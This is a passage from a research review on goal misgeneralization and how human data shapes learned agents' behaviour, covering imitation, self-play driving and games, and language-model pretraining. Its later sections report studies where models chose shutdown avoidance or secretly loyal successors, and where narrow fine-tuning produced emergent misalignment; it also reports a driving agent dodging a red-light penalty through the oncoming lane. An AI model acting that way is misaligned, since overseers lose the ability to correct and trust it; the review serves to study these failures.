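Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this. The first covers ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In practice, training finds a policy whose average score is only within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the true goal from a wrong one. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the wrong goal after training still scores within that margin during training. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find that policy.

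The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible will score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. This rules out a serious case of goal misgeneralization, but under demanding conditions:

- The adversary always finds the mixture of levels with the highest regret. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
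- The agent can observe which level it is in. If it can't, the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.
- The levels that separate the goals are available for training.
- The reward is correct in those levels.

The researchers tested the idea in three simulated maze games. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10% and also tried none. In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method they tried succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. The most advanced adversary edited promising levels to make similar ones. When it knew the best possible score for each level, it worked in all three games at every share above zero.

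In practice, the adversary usually has to estimate that score, for example from the best result the agent has achieved so far. This caused problems in a game where the agent collects keys and earns rewards for opening chests. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, a policy that keeps opening one appears to have no regret, although it misses two. With estimated scores, the most advanced adversary did worse in this game than ordinary training. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, have since developed a better estimate that identifies more of the challenging levels, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance in new levels, not to check which goal the agent learned.

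These results only partly support self-chosen practice. They show that a program can find informative situations that people would rarely think to include. But people still supply the reward, and without it the adversary couldn't identify running to the corner as a mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a human-written reward may be wrong in such unusual situations.

An agent that chooses rarely visited states as its goals might learn to reach both the cheese and the corner, but it would still have to infer from a demonstration which one a person wants. If the cheese is in the corner during that demonstration, the agent again can't tell which of the two is the goal.

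### Copying the brake light

Agents that learn from human demonstrations have a similar problem, known as causal confusion. They respond to a cue that accompanies the expert's action instead of to what caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking well, the car may learn to brake only when the light is already on. It would then fail to brake for a pedestrian who steps out while the light is off.

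The experiments used two control tasks and three Atari games. Each imitator saw the same demonstrations, but one version also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Imitators with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never matched them, even though the information should have made the tasks easier. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't seen, but it played worse.

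De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's experiment with simulated driving. An imitator that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions. A good score on recorded human behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an imitator has learned the reasons for that behaviour.

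To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act using any subset of its inputs. Each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ inputs represents a different guess about what caused the expert's actions. They let the network act in the environment and used the total reward from each attempt to work out which guesses were best. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert what to do in situations where the guesses disagreed also helped in those tasks, but it didn't work in the Atari games.

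Besides the original recordings, the remedy needs either practice by the imitator or answers from an expert. Practice helped only because the environment returned a reward, so this supports combining human data with trial and error rather than practice without human guidance. The method also needs inputs that separate the possible causes, which camera images alone don't do.

Later researchers found other forms of causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that learn to repeat the previous action, which is often a good prediction because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Human feedback can cause similar mistakes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study of three robot tasks in which agents learned the wrong reward from people's preferences, even with many comparisons. Adding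 preferences to self-chosen practice could therefore introduce the same problem.

Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that one group instead blames covariate shift, in which an imitator's own actions take it into situations its demonstrators never faced. Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved under either diagnosis.

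They also prove that more data cannot remove one form of the problem. They wanted a small add-on module to learn to correct a robot's movements from an operator who sometimes takes over. In the natural design, the module receives the robot's intended action and is trained to output the difference between that and the operator's action. But the module can cancel the intended action, and it must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. The researchers solved this by hiding the intended action from the module. In a test of plugging a connector into a socket, their full method raised the robot's success rate from 10% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

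### Robots that carry out the old task

A car that fails to brake is incompetent rather than competent at the wrong thing. Recent experiments with imitation-trained robots come closer to the CoinRun result. They use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues tested three such models in familiar simulated scenes, but asked them to do a different task from the one they had learned there.

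| Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In training, the models could infer most of the task from the scene, so they learned little from the instruction. With no instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed 51.7% of the original tasks. Removing the object used in the old task raised the models' average success on one set of new instructions from 20% to 40%. This suggests that they were able to follow more of the new instructions but tended to go for the familiar object instead.

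Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined what $\pi_{0.5}$ does when the instruction or scene changes. In 69% of 381 tests, it carried out a behaviour it had learned from demonstrations, either the original task, another task or a mixture. Only 4% of tests ended without coherent behaviour. When the researchers swapped two objects and also moved one a little, the robot adjusted its reach correctly but went for the wrong object in all nine attempts.

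More demonstrations of the same kind helped little. Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 25% to 100% of the original set, and success on tests that required a different action stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction called for different movements in different scenes, and trained on matching pairs together. On a real robot, with each version trained on 400 demonstrations, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

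The robot must also be able to see what has changed. In one simulated test, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data reduces reliance on shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

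Variety in training seems to matter more than whether the data came from people. An agent trained on rewards ran past the coin, and robots trained on demonstrations reached for the wrong object, because their training rarely separated the intended goal from an easier one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) presents a general, formal argument that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce the wrong one, even if every training label is correct.

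The type of pretraining affects which kinds of variety an agent sees. People who record demonstrations often show only one or two tasks in each scene. An agent that practises its own goals could try hundreds of arrangements of the same objects, which should make it less likely to treat one arrangement as the only possible goal. People would still have to teach it which arrangement an instruction refers to.

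### Goals the agent has never practised

A goal-conditioned policy can also go wrong because the goal it receives is unfamiliar. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test of policies trained with contrastive learning, the general approach that contrastive IRL also uses. The policies trained on goals in only one quarter of the workspace and then received goals from all of it. They did worse than policies trained on goals from the whole workspace, although performance dropped less for a version designed to exploit the workspace's symmetry. The test measures skill, but it shows that a policy can accept a goal as input without being able to reach it.

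A bigger problem arises when the goal is impossible. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) studies agents that generate their own intermediate targets. Some of these targets can't exist, and others can't be reached from where the agent is. An agent may judge such a target favourable and commit to it, or wrongly reject a reachable target and choose a riskier one. One cause is a common training method that treats states the agent has reached as if they had been its goals. The agent then learns only about targets it has experienced and gets no practice at recognising impossible ones.

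Contrastive IRL also learns from states that the agent has reached, so it may share this weakness. For example, it might infer the goal "standing at the far right, where the coin is" from a demonstration in which somebody finishes a CoinRun level. In a new level with the coin in the middle, no position matches that description, and the owner can't tell from the logged goal whether the policy will favour the coin or the far right.

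One remedy is to train the agent on examples of unreachable targets so that it can learn to reject them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this can reduce both failures of skill and goal misgeneralization. However, a reachability check won't catch a target that is easy to reach but isn't what the owner meant.

### Forecasting a goal from the training history

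Wrong goals can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026) tested this more directly than most in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained most of them on a second shape. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

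The agents could have behaved erratically, because their training had never asked them to choose between these pairs. Instead, their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If two objects' scores differ by 2, for example, the agent should choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs.

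Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It simulates how training would change ten numbers, one for each colour or shape. They fitted it only to agents trained on one object, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. The last object alone wasn't enough to predict those preferences, because preferences from the first stage persisted. If both objects shared a feature, such as being crosses, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature.

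This persistence is a reason to care about pretraining, since later training may not erase the goals an agent learned first. But Brown and Young's agents each learned only one or two fixed goals. An agent that practises thousands of goals and receives each one as an input might keep weaker or different preferences.

The forecasts may not carry over to other settings either. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite. They trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both teams used similar image-processing networks and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, yet a forecast based on one experiment would have been wrong for the other.

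The results of Fang and colleagues suggest that when an imitation-trained robot fails to follow a new instruction, a reasonable first guess is that it will do the old task. An agent pretrained on self-chosen goals has no demonstrated task to fall back on, so its mistakes might be harder to predict. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments compares the two kinds of pretraining directly. Researchers could test it by training both kinds of agent in the same mazes, showing them the same few demonstrations with the cheese in the corner, and then moving the cheese. People would write down where they expected each agent to go before seeing the result.

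## Systems built with and without human data

Engineers have sometimes built two systems for the same task, one with human data and one without. Both are given the same objective, such as winning a game or reaching a destination without crashing, so comparing them shows how predictable an agent's behaviour is to people who already know its objective, but not what goals the agents themselves have. The evidence on predictability is mostly indirect, because researchers usually measured how well the agents worked with people or how closely they matched recorded human behaviour.

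None of these agents chose its own goals either. Most of those trained without human data learned by self-play, practising with or against copies of themselves for rewards that people wrote. Self-play is still the largest-scale example of practice without demonstrations.

### Go with and without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from human games. An early version of its network, trained on 30 million positions, could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. AlphaGo still played the unexpected move 37 against Lee.

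AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone. It was given only the rules and the positions of the stones, and it began by playing random moves. At each turn, a search guided by a neural network explored possible continuations. The network was then trained to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game, which made the next round of search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind (2017) attributed this to the program being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

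The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but after less than a day of training, AlphaGo Zero could beat it. Professional play was therefore a worse guide to AlphaGo Zero's next move than to the human-trained network's, though the result of a game between them was much easier to forecast than the moves.

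Unfamiliar habits cost an agent nothing in a game like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $U(\pi,\sigma)$ be the agent's expected score when it plays strategy $\pi$ and its opponent plays $\sigma$. The best score it can guarantee is

$$v=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}U(\pi,\sigma).$$

A strategy that achieves this scores at least $v$ against every opponent, including people the agent has never played. If a person plays badly, the agent may score more than $v$.

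This guarantee does not hold when the players share a score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. In the competitive example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points to each player, but the human makes a different choice and each gets 1.

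### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people. They used half of the recordings to train a model of a human cook by behavioural cloning.

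One agent learned by self-play and another by playing with a population of other agents. A third started with self-play and gradually switched to practising with the cook cloned from human data. All three earned their reward by delivering soup, so human data affected only which partner the third agent practised with.

Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the cloned cook scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The differences were larger in simulation, where a second cloned cook replaced the person. In simulation, agents that simply copied people tended to score between the self-play agent and the one that had practised with the first cloned cook.

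The self-play agents had fixed habits that people didn't share. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. But some players learned an agent's habits during a game and adjusted to them. Because the habits were consistent, people could learn to predict the agents if they had time to practise and mistakes did little harm.

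A cloned cook also behaves more randomly than a copy of the agent, so the third agent may have benefited from variety rather than from human data as such. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that training with varied partners can help even without human data. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saved each one at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The researchers call this method Fictitious Co-Play.

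The study compared Fictitious Co-Play with self-play, population training and training with a model that imitates human players. Each of 114 people played with agents from every method. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher with people than all the others, including the one trained with the human model, and people strongly preferred it. Training with less skilled partners was essential. The agent and a simulated human delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained solely with fully trained partners.

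This suggests that self-play agents clash with people largely because they have only worked with themselves. Yet practising with partners of varied skill and habits doesn't prepare an agent for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, making mixed soups that were worth nothing. Its practice partners had all been learning to maximise the score, so none had simply preferred tomatoes. The paper recommends adding partners with more varied preferences, but then somebody has to decide which preferences people are likely to have, which is again the problem of the goal prior.

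Another approach is to train an agent on deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained this way scored higher with them than an expert human partner did.

### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver scores 1 if both keep to their own right or both to their own left, and 0 otherwise. If a share $p$ of drivers keep right, keeping right scores $p$ on average and keeping left scores $1-p$, so keeping right is better whenever $p$ is more than a half.

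In self-play, the other drivers are copies of the agent. If slightly more of them happen to keep right early in training, keeping right earns more reward, so the habit spreads until they all do it. Another training run could just as easily end with everyone keeping left. Both results are equilibria, meaning no driver can do better by switching sides alone. The reward is the same in each, so nothing in training favours the side that people use.

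Ten separate choices of this kind allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ conventions. If each choice were a coin toss, self-play would match people on all ten in only one of 1,024 runs, on average. The odds are usually better because the layout of a road or a kitchen makes some conventions more convenient than others.

Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, has many such choices. The players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, they write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The rules make it impossible to win without help from others, according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to show who their allies are through their moves, for example by supporting another player's unit.

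Most agents for no-press Diplomacy learned from human play. One of them, DipNet, trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, which used no human data. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, but in the full game its success depended on who else was playing. A single agent trained on human data lost heavily to six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human data. DORA had found a very different equilibrium from the one those agents used. This problem doesn't always arise in games with more than two players. Self-play has produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, for example.

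In 2022, researchers combined the two approaches by rewarding agents for good results while penalising them for departing from a model of human play. Developers use the same kind of penalty when they train language models with rewards. If $\tau$ is the model of human play, $Q(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy in a simple version is

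$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the two moves are equally good, the agent will choose them in the same proportions. If $\lambda$ is 1, the agent will choose the rarer move 23% of the time when it is worth 1 point more and 94% of the time when it is worth 5 points more. The agent therefore follows people when the moves are close in value and departs from them when another move is much better.

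*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that an agent with this kind of penalty predicted human moves at least as accurately as pure imitation did, and played substantially better. In Go, the stronger program had been worse at predicting human moves. A likely reason is that good human Diplomacy players also think ahead, so adding planning to a model of their habits makes it more like them.

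### Which driving habits people wrote into the reward

The shape of the road and the laws of physics largely determine how a car should move, but drivers also rely on shared conventions. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, trained a single driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow without recordings of people. The policy controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world, and covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days of training.

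When the researchers set every driver to put safety first, cars driving among copies of the same policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. In 44,097 test scenes based on real traffic, the policy had 187 collisions, of which the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault. It scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated driving resembles human driving, better than several systems trained to predict recorded behaviour.

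Still, the researchers had written many human driving habits into the reward, which had nine terms:

- rewards for reaching points along the route and for making progress
- a reward for following the lane's direction and staying near its centre
- penalties for collisions and for leaving the road
- penalties for harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light
- a small penalty for each moment that passes while the car is moving

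The lane term in the reward directly encouraged driving on the correct side of the road, so that behavior did not emerge from self-play. The agents did learn on their own to take turns when two lanes merge and to turn around at a blocked road. The researchers also kept simulated red lights to ten seconds or less, so that agents heavily penalized for running them never gained by doing so.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) later tested more closely which rules emerge, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained much smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with a similar reward. Their better agent turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests, but did much worse on rules about who goes first. In 63 tests, two cars controlled by the agent approached a junction, and the one on the side road had a stop line in front of it. They never collided, but the car on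 the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one test. The cars had learned to avoid each other without relying on the stop line, so a human driver who used it to predict which car would give way would have been wrong more often than right.

The reward didn't include giving way to pedestrians either. The agent stopped for 39% of the people waiting at a crossing. When someone was already crossing, it gave way 85% of the time, usually by driving behind them.

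Even a rule included in the reward could fail. The agent lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in a standard driving test. In about 16% of them, the agent avoided the line by driving into the oncoming lane. Most of the others happened because the test defined a violation differently from the training. The Apple agent rarely ran red lights in the same test. Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar and don't know why the results differed.

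### Adding half an hour of human driving

Instead of writing more rules, researchers can penalise a self-play agent for departing from human driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, rewarded agents only for reaching a destination. They also trained a behavioural-cloning policy $\tau$ on 30 minutes of recorded driving and penalised some of the agents by

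$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

If the cloned policy brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps going, an agent that brakes with probability 0.1 gets a penalty of 1.76. An agent with the same probabilities as the clone gets none. The penalty makes the two training objectives slightly different, although the driving task is the same.

When driving among copies of themselves in the training scenes, agents with and without the penalty both reached their destinations about 93% of the time, but the penalty brought their paths about 60% closer to those of the recorded drivers. The researchers then put one agent at a time into 10,000 new scenes in which all the other vehicles followed human recordings. Agents without the penalty collided in 27.3% of tests, and those with it in 14.7%. The cloned policy had a similar collision rate, 14.4%, but reached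 its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for agents with the penalty.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a much faster simulator in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their agents had about 63 years of simulated practice, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The table gives results from 10,000 new scenes with recorded human traffic. SMART was trained by imitation, with some further training in simulation.

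| Training | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

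Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. The remaining crashes were also milder. Of these, 2.0% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% of at-fault collisions among agents without human data. But the agents with human data left the road about twice as often. Agents in the 2024 experiments also left the road more often as the penalty grew stronger, because they copied some of the cloned policy's mistakes.

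The self-play agents differed from people mostly in how fast they drove. They finished a scene in 38 steps on average, while agents trained with human data took 64, kept a greater distance from other cars and gave way at junctions. People usually want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. Self-play encourages an agent to hurry even when nobody asked it to, because any delay reduces a discounted reward.

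This difference in speed also makes the collision results harder to interpret. A recorded car can't brake or swerve to avoid a collision, so an agent that reaches a junction earlier than the original driver may hit a car that a real person would have stopped. Counting only at-fault collisions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Neither study tested the agents with real drivers.

SMART's driving looked the most human, scoring 0.755 on a realism test, compared with 0.725 for self-play with 30 minutes of human data and 0.680 for self-play alone. Yet it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the agent with 30 minutes of data. A system can closely match typical human driving and still make bad mistakes in the rare moments that matter most for safety.

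Other recent papers disagree about how much human data is worth adding. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that agents that only maximise a reward may behave unpredictably around people, and it uses a large model of human driving to guide self-play. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a network that drives from camera images learned from a self-play teacher, without copying any human driving, and completed more of its routes than versions of the same network trained by behavioural cloning. However, its training still included some human movement, because the pedestrians and cyclists followed recordings of real people.

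### Reasoning without worked examples

A similar comparison exists for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two such models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without worked examples. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists two kinds of reward, for correct answers and for putting the reasoning in the required format. People decided what counted as correct, unlike in later work where language models write their own tasks.

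R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. The reward did not penalize this, since a correct answer scored the same whether the steps before it were in English, Chinese or both.

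R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on human text in several languages, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives that multilingual training as the reason R1-Zero mixed languages. R1-Zero and R1 were both first trained to imitate human text and differed only in their later training. Comparing them shows what can happen when developers add rewards to an imitator, but not how a model would reason if it had never learned from people.

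To make R1 easier to follow, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that some of these came from R1-Zero and that human annotators had corrected them. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly reduced performance, although the finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, higher than R1-Zero. R1 also went through several other stages of training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the human examples. Readable reasoning lets people check the steps, which they couldn't easily do with R1-Zero, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

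### When human data makes behaviour easier to predict

Human data helped most when many ways of doing the task earned about the same reward. Two cooks can walk round a kitchen in either direction, and two cars at a junction can avoid each other whichever goes first. The reward is about the same either way, so an agent's choice depends on its training partners or on chance. The formula for penalised play predicts this pattern, because in it human habits determine the choice between equally good actions but have little influence when one action is much better.

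Human data mattered less when the task ruled out most alternatives. Go's rules determine who wins, so AlphaGo Zero could depart from human habits and still do what people expected overall. The Tartu agent showed the difference between behaviour the task determined and behaviour it left open. It almost always turned from the correct lane, which the route and the lane rewards both favoured, but it didn't learn that a car at a stop line should wait.

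This may also explain why half an hour of recorded driving was enough. Choosing one of 1,024 conventions takes only ten yes-or-no answers, while learning to control a car takes far more experience, which a simulator can supply. But agents can learn only the conventions that a short recording contains. In the 200 hardest scenes that Cornelisse and colleagues could find, the agents with human data still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of tests.

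An agent pretrained on self-chosen goals would probably need similar help with habits such as which side to pass a person on and how fast to move near them. A small amount of human data might teach it these habits after it has learned to reach its goals. That data would be less useful for checking the goal itself, because a robot can move through a kitchen as its owner expects while carrying the cup to the wrong place.

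## What language models take from human text

Self-play agents learned some human habits from half an hour of recorded driving, but it is harder to tell whether imitation also passes on human objectives. Language models are the best agents for studying this question because they have imitated more human behaviour than any others. Their training text contains the motives of nurses, con artists and fictional robots, and an imitation-trained agent could in principle learn any of these motives.

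### Changing the stories about AI

The most direct experiment varied how the training text portrayed AI, then tested what the models chose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed evil non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Other language models wrote these documents, which ranged from news articles to science fiction and showed AI systems behaving either badly or well when faced with high-stakes choices.

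The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The bad option always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

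| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI-related documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders, so a model that ignored the content of the questions would score about 50%. The model trained on ordinary web text scored not far from that, and training on stories of badly behaved AI moved its score only to about 50%. Training on stories of well-behaved AI gave the model a clear leaning, including in situations the stories didn't cover.

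Only the filtered model tests the effect of people's own writing about AI. Removing that writing from the training data cut bad choices from 45% to 31%, so ordinary web text does seem to pass on some expectation that AI behaves badly. The larger drop, to 9%, came from adding documents that AI models had written to the researchers' design. It shows that a model can learn to make good choices by learning to predict descriptions of good conduct. But the researchers chose that conduct, so this is closer to specifying an objective in prose than to learning one from people.

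The differences partly persisted after later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one also trained on stories of well-behaved AI.

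However, the model trained on stories of badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. These stories caused a lasting increase in bad choices in some versions where the researchers added them only towards the end of pretraining. Stories of well-behaved AI also worked when added late. A model given about a tenth as many of them in a short extra stage made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the stories ran throughout. Adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered the models' average score on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

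A multiple-choice answer shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. These models were too weak to work as agents, so the study could not test whether they would act the same way with real tools. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning. The good stories did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

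### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

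*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls from the original experiment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational code was just as flawed as the code that produced the effect, so the difference had to come from the reason for writing it.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in many models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another language model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. Models fine-tuned on good advice from the same fields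 gave at most one such answer in 240. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions and reports similar rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% on finance data and 27.3% on sports data.

A model's bad answers can have little to do with the topic it was trained on. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The team got comparable results with wrong advice in seven other fields, including mathematics and career development. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

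*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours the explanation that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and training it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. So eroded safety training can't be the whole explanation.

Harmless training data can also make models misaligned. In *Position*, a critique of research in this area, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Those rates are much lower than Vetter and colleagues found, but comparable to the 4.01% that another team had reported after training on bad code. Since harmless preferences can have a similar effect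 to bad code, the models may not be learning malice from their examples.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

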